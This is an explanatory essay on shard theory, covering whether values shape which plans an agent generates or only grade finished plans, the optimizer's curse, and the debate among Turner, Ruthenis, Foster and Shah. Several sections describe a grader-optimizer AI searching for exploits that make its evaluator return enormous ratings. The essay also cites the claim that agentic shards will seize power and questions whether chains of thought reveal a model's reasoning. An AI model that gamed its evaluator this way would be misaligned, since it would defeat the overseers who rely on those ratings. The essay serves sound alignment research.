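# Whether values shape which plans are generated or grade finished plans

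## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Shard theory is an account of how people, and perhaps trained AI systems, acquire their values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in 2022, when Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). According to the summary in CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, values are influences on decisions that become active only in some contexts, and rewarding experiences build them up. For example, if a friend's smile is rewarding, the thought that led to it ("tell her a joke" or "go and see her") becomes a little more likely the next time the friend is near. Pope and Turner call such a learned influence a shard.

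In one part of the theory, Turner claims that a person's values have much of their effect before she compares options, by shaping what she notices and which options she thinks of at all. On the more familiar view, she thinks of some options first and her values then rank them. Turner also argues that an AI system with values that work this way would avoid a failure that threatens any system built to search for highly rated plans.

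An ordinary decision shows the contrast. A woman gets home at six with nothing arranged. In one version, she writes down ten ways to spend the evening, including a film, a run, her tax return, choir practice and a phone call to her sister. She gives each a mark out of ten and makes the phone call, which has the highest mark. In the other version, she makes no list. She sees the choir folder on the hall table, remembers that her sister had a job interview today, and thinks vaguely about making soup. Nothing else occurs to her, and she rings her sister.

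She spends the evening the same way in both versions. In the first, her affection for her sister raises the grade she gives the phone call. In the second, it makes her think of the call, and she never considers the tax return.

A *plan* is a sequence of steps that an agent could carry out. The steps may include further thinking, so "look up what is on at the cinema and then decide" is a plan. A *candidate* is a plan, or part of one, that the agent has thought of. Out of an enormous number of possible evenings, the woman has ten candidates in the first telling and three in the second. The *generator* is whatever produces candidates, and the *evaluator*, which the 2022 posts call a grader, is whatever scores or ranks them. The *world model* is the part of the agent that predicts what would follow from a plan. The woman's world model predicts that her sister will be asleep by ten, while the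 judgement that it would be a pity to miss her comes from her evaluator.

Both tellings contain all of these parts. In the first, something had to generate the list of ten, and in the second, she still had to choose one option out of three. Only an idealised agent that considers every possible plan has no meaningful generator. For any other agent, the dispute is about whether values act when plans are generated or when finished plans are graded.

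### Strong and weak forms

The strong form of the claim is that values mainly affect generation and attention, and that scoring complete plans is a minor part of what they do. The weak form is that values affect generation and attention as well as scoring. Turner's posts contain passages that fit either form, since he also describes shards as grading plans.

The weak form is easy to believe, and people with no interest in shard theory have reached a similar view. In psychology, Morris et al. propose that people use value twice when choosing what to do. They first assemble a short list of options from a rough, stored sense of what is usually good, which is habit-like and takes little computation. They then choose from the list by carefully working out what would be good in the case at hand.

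The strong form could more easily be proved wrong. Suppose someone scrambled the marks the woman gives her options without changing how those options come to mind. If the strong form is right, most of her evenings should go on much as before, because she already cares about nearly everything that occurs to her. If her values mostly affect the marks, she should do her taxes as often as she rings her sister.

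Aronowitz (2024) gives a philosophical version of the idea in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*. She imagines Masha, who grew up under Jewish religious law, sincerely gave it up, and still asks herself at lunchtime whether to have meat or dairy. Masha's explicit values are secular, but the old law still shapes the question she starts from, and "meat or dairy?" can lead to a different meal from "spicy or not?". Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly holds her former values, and that they survive in the way she divides up her possibilities. This is not quite the same as which options come to mind, though the question a person starts from strongly influences which options can come up next. The effect is also not just a matter of what a person knows, since, as Aronowitz points out, someone can have the concept of jai alai, a ball game, and never ask herself whether to play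 it.

Masha's options and her scores reflect different commitments, which would be hard to make sense of if generating and scoring options were a single process. This holds even if, as one could object, her question is just a leftover habit. Because Masha is an invented case, the example shows only that generation and scoring could reflect different commitments. Aronowitz also restricts the argument to agents with limited computing power. An ideal reasoner might not need to divide up its options in advance, and then values could not influence that step.

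### Goodhart pressure and the optimizer's curse

Whether values shape plans as they are generated or grade finished ones matters outside psychology mainly because evaluators make mistakes. A plan can get a high score because it is good or because the evaluator has overrated it, so choosing the plan with the highest score selects for both quality and overrating. *Goodhart pressure*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of selection on an imperfect measure to favour cases where the measure is wrong.

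Its best-understood form is a statistical result. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. Picking the highest estimate creates this bias even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. In their example, which the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, and all of that is error.

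With n equally good plans, the expected overrating is the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution:

n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the density of one error at x, Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that the other n − 1 errors all fall below x, and the factor n is there because any of the n plans could have the largest error. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives values for the expected gap between the largest and smallest draw, which is twice this quantity. Halving them gives 1.16 for the best of 5 plans and 2.51 for the best of 100.

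Equally good plans are the worst case, because the errors alone then determine which plan scores highest. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, reran their simulations and confirmed that the expected disappointment falls as the plans' true values move further apart. If the true values are also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation of 1 as the errors, half the variance in the scores is real and half is error. The top score's lead over the average splits the same way. The best of 5 scores lies about 1.64 above the average, of which 0.82 is error and 0.82 is real merit.

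| Candidates scored | Average overrating of the top scorer, all plans equally good | Average overrating when true worth varies as much as the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 |

In the right-hand column, the chosen plan is better than an average plan by exactly the amount it is overrated. A longer list therefore leads to both a better evening and a larger disappointment. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), by a statistician who had published on the same problem in 2007, makes the general point that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of what the choice will bring, and that the choice itself need not be bad.

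Going from ten candidates to three, as between the two tellings of the woman's evening, cuts the overrating in the equal-plans case from 1.54 to 0.85. That reduction comes from the smaller number of candidates, not from her values, since three options that came to mind at random would have cut it just as much.

Smith and Winkler also proposed correcting each estimate by Bayesian methods before believing it. In the right-hand case, this means pulling every score halfway back towards the average. The ranking stays the same and the average disappointment disappears. But the correction works only if the decision-maker knows roughly how large the errors are and how much the plans really differ. Turner repeats an older objection that a search over a very wide range of plans will tend to find any place where the assumptions about these are badly wrong.

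None of these numbers is alarming. With normally distributed errors, the overrating grows so slowly that it is still just under 5 with a million candidates. It becomes dangerous only if the evaluator sometimes makes much larger errors.

### Turner's argument and the grader-optimizer

Turner's first essay on the problem, written with Garrett Baker in 2022, is about mistakes of that size. An *exploit* is a plan that scores far above its true worth because of an error in the evaluator. Turner considers a common proposal for building a safe AI system, in which one component proposes plans and another grades them. If the designers want diamonds, for example, the grader estimates how many each plan would yield, and the proposer tries to find plans that the grader rates as highly as possible.

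He argues that the proposer in such a system optimizes for high ratings, and that diamonds matter only as a way to get them. While the proposer is not very capable, it behaves almost as if diamonds were its goal, because making them is the easiest way to score well. As it grows more capable, it gets better at finding every kind of highly rated plan, including exploits. In a rich space of plans, some exploit will probably outscore every honest plan, and a proposer that optimizes only for the rating has no reason to reject it.

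Turner illustrates this with two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard. The other cares about doing whatever his mental model of his mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans slightly higher if they involve being near him, so the second child starts to favor those plans. Much later, when he is vastly more intelligent, he discovers that a certain pattern of scribbles on an unused blackboard, with his head tilted at the right angle, makes the model return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The first child never looks for such a pattern, because scribbling on a blackboard is not working hard.

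This argument differs from the table above because of the jump from nine to ten million. When errors are mild and random, a wider search at worst wastes effort and raises false hopes. If a few plans have enormous errors, a wide enough search will choose one of them, and that plan may be worthless or harmful.

The strength of the argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that a capable agent could find exploits in any evaluator we could train. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a proposer of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He did not think making both more intelligent at the same rate would help. He accepted that checking a plan is often easier than inventing one, but not when the inventor knows how the checker works and is designing plans to fool it. He reached these judgements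 by thought experiment. The second assumption is that the agent wants the rating itself.

Turner did not think that ordinary people are in this position. Someone comparing three research projects may underrate one because she was grumpy when she considered it. That may be a real mistake, but she is in no danger of talking herself into catastrophe. Turner argued that this is because the plans people normally consider contain only small errors of this kind. He wanted an AI design with the same property, one that pursues a goal competently without searching for whatever its evaluator rates highest. To achieve this, he proposed values that steer which plans the AI generates in the first place.

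Many readers thought Turner was condemning any agent that scores its options, which would include nearly all agents. He ruled this reading out in a note he added to the essay in December 2022. He uses *grader-optimizer* to mean an agent whose main or only aim is to get a high output from an evaluator, not any agent that uses one. For example, he is not a grader-optimizer if he thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, but he would be one if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan that he would rate as most fun. He calls the contrasting kind of agent a *values-executor*. It pursues the thing it values, and comes up with highly rated plans as a side effect.

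The woman who marks evenings out of ten has no reason to inflate her marks, because she wants a good evening. But if she wanted high marks for their own sake, and had learned that she always gives three extra points to anything involving candles, she might light candles for any activity, even her tax return, just to raise its score.

The clarification also separates where values act in an agent, on the generator or the evaluator, from whether the agent wants the thing itself or a high rating. A person can score a long list of plans for an evening and care only about how the evening goes. In principle, training could also tune an agent's generator to produce only plans aimed at a high rating from its evaluator, and its values would then act early without making it any safer. Critics dispute whether Turner's definition describes a real class of agents at all.

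Two questions remain about his proposal. Does an agent whose values shape its candidate plans really differ from one whose values score them, or is the shaping just evaluation done earlier? If they do differ, does the difference protect the agent from Goodhart pressure, or do the evaluator's errors reappear in the generator?

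## How shard theory says values steer planning

Both questions depend on what a value does while an agent is thinking. When Turner says that he values doing well at school, he means that in many situations something in his head makes him more likely to choose plans that lead to learning, good grades and his classmates' respect. He is describing a tendency in how he decides, not a score he tries to maximize.

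He also puts this in symbols. C is the set of mental contexts in which an agent can make a decision, A is the set of its possible actions, and the agent's *policy* is the function π: C → A, which maps contexts to actions. In a person, the policy is the brain, and a shard is a circuit within it. A context includes what the agent sees and hears, how hungry it is, what it has just remembered and what plan it is halfway through making. Actions include thoughts, because people decide what to think about next as well as what to do physically. A shard can therefore steer planning by making a mental action, such as "think about the shops", more or less likely.

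### The candy rules

Turner's worked example is a person who values candy. He breaks the candy shard into small if-then rules, which he calls subshards, and gives three of them:

1. If the thing in the center of the visual field looks like candy, grab it.
2. If hunger is above 50, sugar level is below 6, and the current half-formed plan makes candy seem obtainable, tell the planner to make getting candy a subgoal.
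3. If someone says "candy" and hunger is above 20, salivate.

The numbers are arbitrary. He supposes a real candy shard would have a few thousand such rules, built up by tens of thousands of rewarding experiences over a lifetime.

An animal that never plans could have the first and third rules, but the second affects planning. Suppose the person is hungry and has begun to think about walking to the post office. The route passes a sweet shop, so the unfinished plan brings candy to mind as something she could get, and the rule fires. She starts to wonder whether the shop is open and whether she has any change. The rule has given the planner something new to work on, without comparing a trip that includes candy with one that doesn't. If she had been planning an afternoon at home, with no sweet shop in mind, the rule would have done nothing.

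Turner argues that no single rule matters much. The person still values candy if she loses the salivation rule, if its hunger threshold drops from 20 to 14, or if "sweets" sets it off instead of "candy". Changing the concept at the center of the rules would matter more. If every rule referred to flowers instead of candy, she would eat flowers when hungry. How often she meets the situations that activate the rules also matters, since a shard has no effect if nothing triggers it.

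This dependence on context gives values another way to steer planning, because an agent can influence which contexts it will be in later. Turner imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive toward his wife. If he knows this about himself, he will keep away from the house. On the podcast AXRP, Pope gave a similar explanation for why dieters hide Oreos. Hiding them makes sense if seeing an Oreo would activate a shard that is inactive now, but it would not help someone who weighed taste against fitness on a single fixed scale.

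### What it means to bid

Several shards are usually active at once, and they push in different directions. Pope and Turner describe the process that produces a single plan as a kind of bidding. In their example of a baby who has learned to like juice, the active juice shard does whatever would have made juice-drinking plans more likely in the past, which they call bidding for those plans.

LawrenceC's summary of the theory, *Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, gives a more definite account, in which the shard bids by changing the information the planner works from. If remembering juice has tended to lead to plans with juice in them, reinforcement will have strengthened the habit of remembering juice at the right moments. But if the baby's brain has never tried drawing the planner's attention to a juice pouch, reinforcement can't have strengthened that habit, and the shard is no more likely to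 do it than anything else at random. On this account, shards do no planning or searching of their own and only repeat what has worked before.

Reinforcement can also work on thoughts that lead to no visible action. In the example of the friend's smile from CHAI, the reward comes from outside. Pope adds that anything that reliably precedes a reward can become rewarding too, as when a dog comes to like the sound its trainer makes before giving it a treat. He also thinks that parts of the brain assess thoughts as they occur and reward or discourage them directly. A person could then learn to turn away from a rude thought before saying anything, without anyone else noticing.

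Pope illustrates this mechanism with an experiment on a language model. Researchers attach a small classifier to the model's internal state and train it, on only 200 examples, to tell positive from negative sentiment. While the model is writing, they adjust its internal state in the direction the classifier rates as more positive, and the model starts to write cheerfully. The classifier evaluates sentiment, but it influences the words the model is about to produce, before there is a finished text to grade.

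The word "bid" can also mean something much closer to grading. One reader compared the original account to Stephan Guyenet's description, in *The Hungry Brain*, of the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Different regions of the lamprey's brain specialize in different behaviors, such as fleeing or tracking prey. Each region sends a stronger signal the more valuable its behavior looks at that moment, and another structure lets the strongest signal through. These bids score ready-made options, as an evaluator would, whereas the baby's bid is a memory of juice, which changes the options themselves and so acts as part of a generator. Knowing that shards bid therefore doesn't settle whether they grade plans or shape which plans are generated.

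On AXRP, Pope said that values both bias which plans people think of and let them compare plans once they have them. For example, a person who is asked how to get his mother out of a burning building thinks first of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, though that would also get her out. Values can affect what comes to mind even when people are only trying to make a prediction. Pope's example is an experiment that penalizes groups of beetles for breeding too fast. People tend to expect the beetles to nobly limit their breeding, which he says is the wrong prediction about evolution.

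Filan objected that what comes to mind also depends on habit and what is easy, and that much of this has little to do with values in the sense that matters for AI. Pope replied that we call some of these tendencies values mainly because we or other people endorse them. That may be how we use the word, but it doesn't identify a different mechanism, since a habit of thinking about Python and a habit of thinking about one's sister could shape the generator in exactly the same way. Filan also asked whether any given shard can both generate plans and judge them. Pope said there was no evidence to settle this and any answer would be speculation.

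### Value-child's first morning at school

Turner's most detailed account of the mechanism is a story about value-child, the first of the two imaginary children and the one who cares about working hard for its own sake. Turner calls the story speculative. It takes place on the boy's first day at school since his mother gave him this value, and he still has his older fondness for friends and games. The steps below follow the story in order and note what the boy's values do at each one.

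1. His friends greet him and start to talk about Fortnite, a video game. He predicts that this will make him daydream in class and learn less, and he cringes slightly. The prediction comes from his world model, and the cringe is a value *judging* what it predicts.
2. His planning machinery produces an example of what he would like to happen instead, which is that he pays close attention in Mr. Buck's math class. The value is *proposing* a goal.
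3. He notices that he still expects to be thinking about the game during math. Because this bears on something he now cares about, it triggers a query that he has learned to put to his world model: why this prediction? The value is *directing his attention*.
4. The query turns up a cause. He is standing with friends who will go on talking about Fortnite, which will make him think about the game, and those thoughts are rewarding enough to keep themselves going. This step is prediction, although one of the things he predicts is the effect of a rival value, his love of games.
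5. He comes across an old expectation that he will pay only token attention in class. It no longer fits, since he now wants to work hard, so he revises it. He expects to try to concentrate and to daydream anyway. This is prediction too.
6. His new values bid against staying with his friends until class starts, which is a *judgement*. They also bid for him to start planning, and so *direct his attention* again.
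7. He acquires a subgoal, to remove the cause of the distraction. The values are *proposing* what to plan for. One way of doing it comes up, which is to get away from his friends.
8. He asks a boy called Steven about problem 3 in the math homework and starts walking away.

He is aware of very little of this. He feels uncomfortable and finds himself looking for an excuse to leave.

The boy never compares two finished plans. He has one candidate and acts on it, so the story shows how a mind might reach a sensible plan without listing and grading alternatives. But he still makes many judgements along the way. If he had not minded the prospect of daydreaming, the query and the subgoal would not have followed. The story is consistent with the strong form of the claim, which concerns complete plans, because the boy judges only predictions and fragments. Someone who counts those judgements as evaluation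 will think that evaluation plays a large part in producing the plan. Because the story is invented, it can show only that such a mind is conceivable.

### Why Turner calls maximizing a value a type error

Turner argues that if a value is a shard, then "maximize my candy value" is a *type error*, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, like taking the square root of a name. Maximizing requires a function that gives each option a number. A shard takes in a context and influences what the agent does or thinks next, and it need not rank outcomes.

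A formula shows what he means. Neural networks often choose between options by adding up a number for each, called a logit, and turning these into probabilities. Suppose that in context c, shard i adds sᵢ(c, a) to the logit of thought a. Then the probability that a is the next thought is

P(a | c) ∝ exp( Σᵢ sᵢ(c, a) )

When the woman from the first example gets home and remembers her sister's interview, her affection shard might add 2 to the logit of "ring her", which multiplies the odds of her thinking it by e², or about 7.4. At her desk that morning, the same shard added nothing. To maximize this shard, she could only look for the context in which it raises the logit most. That might be a very odd situation, and her sister might be no better off in it. Turner similarly argues that a search for whatever makes a candy shard's neurons fire fastest would probably find an adversarial input,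 and would not find a future full of candy.

The claim has a limit, because the formula does rank her next thoughts within one context, giving 2 to the phone call and 0 to the tax return. But it doesn't rank outcomes across contexts, and she would need such a ranking to maximize the value in any useful sense. Turner admits that people who talk about maximizing their values usually just mean doing as well as possible by what they care about, and that calling this a type error is pedantic in that sense.

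Pope agreed on AXRP that a network must be maximizing something, even if its shards are not functions of the right kind, but he called this uninformative. Researchers can sometimes rewrite a network as an optimizer with an explicit objective, known as an energy function, and get exactly the same outputs by minimizing it. But the energy function is defined over quantities inside the network, not over candy or sisters, and reading it reveals no more about what the network prefers than reading its weights would. To refute Turner, a critic needs to identify a quantity in the agent's world model that the agent could actually try to maximize.

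### Whether a reflective agent can plan without its shards

A commenter on Turner's essay, apparently Thane Ruthenis, argued that people find such quantities all the time. He agreed that shards describe most people's thinking well, but not their thinking at its most effective. Suppose value-child's school closes in a pandemic and he goes to live on a tropical island with a grandmother who never disciplines him. His classroom habits no longer apply. He is now distracted by cake, the sound of the sea and recorded lectures he can always put off, rather than by friends who talk about Fortnite. If his value consisted only of rules learned at school, he would get nothing done until he had slowly learned new ones.

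Ruthenis thinks that a reflective boy can do better. The boy can notice his pull toward schoolwork, imagine how it would act in various situations, and work out that it makes him work hard. He can then adopt "work hard" as an explicit goal, look out for distractions of any kind, and plan around them from the first day. His world model now represents how hard he is working as a quantity that his planner can try to raise in any setting. Ruthenis calls this change a "type conversion".

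In his second example, a person with a no-spiders shard accepts a bet to sleep in a haunted house. He doesn't picture the night in any detail, so he doesn't think of spiders and the shard stays inactive. It activates when he wakes up with a spider on his nose, too late to affect this decision, though he will know better next time. Someone who had adopted "no spiders" as an explicit constraint would have considered whether the plan was likely to involve spiders before agreeing, reasoned that an abandoned house probably has them, and refused.

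The post *Value Formation*, apparently also by Ruthenis, develops the idea into a toy model that follows an agent from a bundle of heuristics to a superintelligent *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. In the discussion of the model, he described a camper alarmed by crunching noises in a forest at night. If the camper works out why he is alarmed, he can choose a site away from a noisy waterfall next time, or teach the rule to his child. He can also see that the rule's purpose is to avoid ambushes, and start watching for strange smells and moving grass. From "avoid ambushes" and similar goals, he can derive "avoid death". Ruthenis expects a sufficiently capable mind to continue until it has combined all its values into one overall goal. By then, its planner sets its own objectives and the shards no longer steer it.

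If this is right, Turner's mechanism describes an early stage in an agent's development. Values would shape a young agent's plans by influencing what it notices and thinks of. As the agent matured and became more capable, it would know what it was aiming for and check its plans against that, so evaluation would matter more.

The main reply, apparently by Charles Foster, was that explicit goals depend on shards. Foster thinks that only circuits left in the brain by earlier learning can make the boy on the island adopt "work hard" as a goal and keep it in mind. He gave the same answer about spiders. A person can learn to check plans for them, but if he has no circuit that makes him averse to spiders, he will think "yep, that plan indeed involves spiders" and carry on with the plan. On Foster's view, the circuit that makes a person abandon such a plan is the same one that makes him recoil from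 a real spider.

Foster also argued that agents plan without a separate planner, by running their ordinary circuits and feeding the output back in as input. He compared this with a language model like GPT, which writes a plan as it writes any other text, by producing a word, adding it to the text and producing the next. When someone wonders about robbing a jewelry store, "jewelry" partly activates "diamond" and "expensive". This weakly activates a diamond shard, which makes the person more likely to continue that line of thought. If the idea then seems better than expected, the brain strengthens the connections that led to it. An existing shard can therefore become active in situations it was not learned in, without anyone working out what the shard is for.

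Foster conceded that the no-spiders shard can't act if the idea of spiders never comes up. Ruthenis said he didn't know exactly how an agent would come to plan on behalf of its shards, but he gave an everyday example taken from another writer. Someone who feels sick and is revolted by the thought of cake can still order one for next week, because she knows she will want it then. She is planning for a desire she doesn't feel now. Foster could say that some other shard is active, perhaps one for being sensible. But if any lasting tendency to act on an explicit goal counts as another shard, no example of this kind could count against him.

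Filan's own diet raises a similar problem. He is a vegan who passes over meat on a menu, though not because he dislikes the taste. Pope, who had just suggested that philosophical reflection rarely influences what people choose to eat, called Filan unusual and attributed his veganism to a learned liking for consistency in one's moral beliefs. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, an abstract principle controls Filan's everyday food choices, which is close to what Ruthenis describes.

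Turner's own examples seem somewhat at odds with Foster's view on whether there is a separate planner. The candy rule sends a subgoal to a planner, and value-child has "general-purpose planning machinery". In the discussion of *Value Formation*, Turner suggested that such machinery could develop from the shards as they come to share parts. An agent would not need five rules that each calculate whether it can reach the other side of the room. A planner could start as part of the shards and still become something that many goals can use.

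The two sides also disagree about whether a mature agent would want to reduce its values to a single goal. Foster thinks that few people ever do. He suspects that most people who take up a moral philosophy go on making nearly all their decisions as before. A man who values time with his family would serve that value poorly by spending several years working out a complete ranking of possible family lives. Pope once expected shards to make every mutually beneficial trade, which would have left the agent behaving much like a maximizer. He came to think that this takes too much computation, since the agent would have to predict every context it might enter and how strongly each shard would act there. Ruthenis grants that this is hard for people but expects it to be trivial for a superintelligence.

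### What would separate the two views

Ruthenis and Foster both expect anyone who thinks of the spiders to stay away from the haunted house, but they disagree about why, so sending people to haunted houses would not settle the matter. A better test would be to remove a person's learned aversion to spiders while leaving intact his knowledge of them and his stated goal of avoiding them. According to Ruthenis, he would still turn down the bet, because the planner works from the explicit goal. On Foster's view, he would notice that there will be spiders and go anyway.

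The test is most informative soon after he adopts the explicit goal. If he had been acting on that goal for years, reinforcement could have built a second aversion around it, and a refusal would prove little.

The second difference concerns the effects of damage to the planner. Ruthenis thinks planning runs on a fairly simple search procedure that is roughly the same for every goal. If so, losing some part of the agent should make it worse at planning for candy, schoolwork and safety alike, but leave its immediate reactions intact. Foster thinks effective planning draws on a vast store of particular knowledge and habits, so he should expect patchier losses, and he should expect the same damage to affect thought that involves no planning. Nobody can remove single values from a person so cleanly, but researchers can attempt both tests on an artificial network. Existing work on planning inside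 such networks is already relevant to the second test.

### Models that reason in written steps

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In one respect, this is a literal version of Foster's picture, because the model generates a piece of text, adds it to its input, and then generates the next piece. This process doesn't require a separate planning module, although training could still have produced something like one inside the network.

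The written text can also supply what Ruthenis needs, an explicit goal in a form that applies to situations the model has never met. A model can write "the user wants this to work offline" near the start of its reasoning, and the sentence stays there for every later step to use. Foster's question still arises, because something in the network must make the model act on that sentence and not merely repeat it. To test whether the model acts on it, one can delete the sentence or replace it with a different goal, then let the model continue. If the plan changes to match, the written goal is steering it. If the plan stays the same, the influence comes from the rest of the text or from the network.

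Shard theorists saw early on that written reasoning might be useful. *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* proposed using it to watch a language model's trained values in action, then using what was learned to give a powerful model a chosen value, such as niceness. The model would then help researchers with the rest of the alignment problem. A commenter on the proposal doubted that chains of thought could reveal enough, even in principle. Turner's story gives some reason to agree. If value-child had written down his thoughts, he would have recorded some discomfort and a question about homework, but almost none of the steps that led to them.

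A later discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, was about how well the theory had held up. One commenter thought it described existing language models fairly well, since they don't seem to be maximizers or to treat reward as their goal. The commenter also thought it fit animals better than adult humans, and expected it to fail for AI systems as they become more intelligent and reflective. The asker wondered whether this was an objection, because LawrenceC lists "agentic shards will seize power" as one of the theory's claims.

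This forecast is much the same as Ruthenis's, and it includes no date or level of ability at which the change should happen. A model that behaves like a bundle of shards is therefore some evidence for Foster's view but hardly any against Ruthenis's, because Ruthenis expects young agents to behave that way.

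## The objection that this only renames evaluation

Someone can accept Turner's account of shards and still suspect that he has only renamed evaluation, since value-child cringes at one prediction and prefers another. Turner gave critics something specific to argue about by writing a short program for an agent that values diamonds, in an appendix to the essay that contains the candy rules. He called the program preliminary and thought it left a lot out.

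### A planner that values diamonds

The program runs as follows:

1. The agent starts from an empty plan, which is to do nothing. Its world model predicts what would follow, and its diamond shard rates the prediction.
2. A generative model samples five modifications of the current plan.
3. The agent takes these one at a time. It predicts what the modified plan would lead to, and the diamond shard rates that prediction.
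4. If the new rating is higher than the current plan's, the modified plan replaces the current one.
5. The agent repeats steps 2 to 4 until the generative model finds no way to improve the plan, and then carries it out.

Let p be the current plan, m a modification, W the world model's prediction and D the diamond shard's rating. The agent accepts m if

D(W(p + m)) > D(W(p))

At this point, Turner's printed program mistakenly predicts the consequences of the old plan p again, where he plainly meant the new one. It therefore checks whether a number is greater than itself, so an agent that ran it would reject every modification and never do anything. The critics all read the program as he intended.

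Suppose that doing nothing would yield no diamonds. The agent first considers modifying that plan by looking at the clock, which would still yield none. It then considers searching the workbench, where the world model predicts it would find two diamonds, so it adopts that modification without checking whether one of the other three is better. A later batch might include spending the morning reading about how to make diamonds, which the world model predicts would yield fifty. Because plans can include thinking, the agent might also decide to run a different kind of search over a narrower set of plans, such as ways to improve its synthesis method.

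This agent improves its current plan one step at a time, which computer scientists call hill climbing, and never looks for the best possible plan. But it still chooses each step by rating predicted outcomes and keeping the plan with the higher rating. Turner's slogan was that values steer optimization, yet in this program the diamond shard only scores outcomes. The generator is part of the world model, and nothing in the program shows the agent's values acting on it.

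Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, raised the problem in the comments. He called the program a "bog-standard consequentialist", meaning an ordinary agent that chooses plans by their predicted results, and had expected Turner to classify it as a grader-optimizer. The sampler and the loop look like an optimizer, and the diamond shard, applied to the world model's predictions, looks like its grader. As far as he could see, the sampler's only purpose was to find modifications that the grader would rate highly.

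This left Turner with a dilemma. If the program is a grader-optimizer, Turner himself has described one that might work. If it isn't one, he should be able to explain why not and how to change it into one.

### Shah's three conditions

Shah wanted a definition because Turner was arguing against several alignment proposals. Approval-directed agents do whatever they predict an overseer would rate highly. In debate, AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. The related proposals of iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling give people AI help in evaluating work they could not evaluate alone. Turner thought all of these would tend to produce grader-optimizers, and that researchers should prefer agents with values of their own.

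According to Shah, that argument needed a definition of "grader-optimizer" that included the systems these proposals might plausibly produce, excluded Turner's program, and implied a high probability of disaster for some reason that did not apply equally to values-executors.

Shah himself tried two possible definitions of a grader-optimizer. In the first, the grader would itself approve of a search for ways to trick it. This requires the grader and the planner to share the aim of high ratings, whereas Turner's definition mentioned only the planner. Shah also thought this first definition wouldn't apply to approval-directed agents. In the second, the planner models the grader, but Turner expects a reflective values-executor to model its own evaluator too, so that it can avoid being fooled.

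Turner replied with several formulations. One was close to the definition in the note to his first essay. In another, a grader-optimizer's planning works against the evaluator. In a third, the grader-optimizer plans about what the evaluator would output, and does not merely use the evaluator to bid a plan up or down. Turner said he didn't think any of them was sufficient. He was still somewhat confused about exactly where to draw the line, so he had relied on examples "in the hope of getting the vibe across".

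He also tried an analogy with how neural networks learn. In gradient descent, a training program repeatedly finds the small change to a network's weights that would most reduce its error, or loss, and makes that change. Every step lowers the loss, at least locally. Turner said it would still be a mistake to treat the trained network as a random pick from all networks with the lowest possible loss. In the same way, improving a plan step by step is very different from picking at random among the plans with the highest possible score.

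Shah thought the random pick was a decent first approximation to what training produces, though he could imagine exceptions, such as a best network hidden in a deep, narrow valley surrounded by high loss. Turner replied with evidence from Pope. The paper on Gopher, a DeepMind language model, compares a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained in the usual way with one of the same size trained to imitate a 7.1-billion-parameter model. Turner argued that if ordinary training already found the lowest loss possible at that size, learning from the larger model could not lower it further.

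This point about gradient descent is fair, but it only partly supports Turner. It shows that a step-by-step search can stop well short of the highest score, which matters if the highest scores belong to exploits, but an agent that stops short has still used scores to get there.

### Caring about diamonds or about the rating

Turner made a more concrete proposal for changing his program into a grader-optimizer, which was to replace the diamond shard with a shard that cares about the diamond evaluator's output. In Shah's description, the original program uses the world model to predict how many diamonds there will be, and the replacement uses it to predict what number the diamond evaluator will give.

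One possible plan is to study the diamond evaluator until the agent finds a numerical error that makes it output infinity. The original agent predicts that this plan will produce no diamonds and rejects it. The altered agent predicts an infinite rating and would plausibly carry out the plan. Shah agreed that the two agents would behave differently in this case.

A commenter on another summary of shard theory, apparently Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, nearly turns this into a definition. In many agents, one part of the algorithm lists plans and another grades them. The commenter distinguishes these from agents whose world model also represents the grader, so that they favor plans they predict it will grade highly. Byrnes reports that Turner confirmed he had been talking only about the second kind.

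This appears to meet two of Shah's conditions. It excludes the diamond program, whose evaluator looks at predicted diamonds, and it seems to include approval-directed agents, which have to predict an overseer's verdict. It is much less clear that it meets the third condition. Shah pointed out that an agent pursuing high ratings might still produce plenty of diamonds if the evaluator examined each plan carefully and gave low marks to any that would lead to someone tricking or replacing the evaluator. The original agent also depends on one of its parts to detect tricks, since its world model has to predict correctly that such a plan will yield no diamonds. On Shah's view, Turner needs the further claim that the diamond evaluator would be much worse at detecting tricks than the world model.

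Shah added that Turner's change affected only the scoring. The sampler and the loop stayed the same, so the altered agent searched no harder for tricks than the original. Turner's best reply was to deny this.

### The activist and the businessman

Turner argued that nobody can realistically change what an agent values without changing anything else, because the experiences that formed the value also shaped which plans the agent thinks of. An animal-welfare activist grades plans by how the animals will fare, while a businessman grades them by how his firm will do. They also come up with different plans, because each has spent years caring about different things, and so has learned from different experiences and become good at predicting and planning in different areas.

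Suppose a farm outside their town comes up for sale. The activist wonders what will happen to the hens and whether a sanctuary could afford the land. The businessman thinks of holiday cottages and a farm shop. If the two exchanged scoring rules overnight, the activist would still think of sanctuaries the next morning, but she would mark them down for losing money. She would still differ from the businessman because she would not have his ideas.

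Turner concluded more generally that a generator and an evaluator are separate in theory but not in practice. To predict what an agent will do, one has to consider the plans it generates together with how it grades them.

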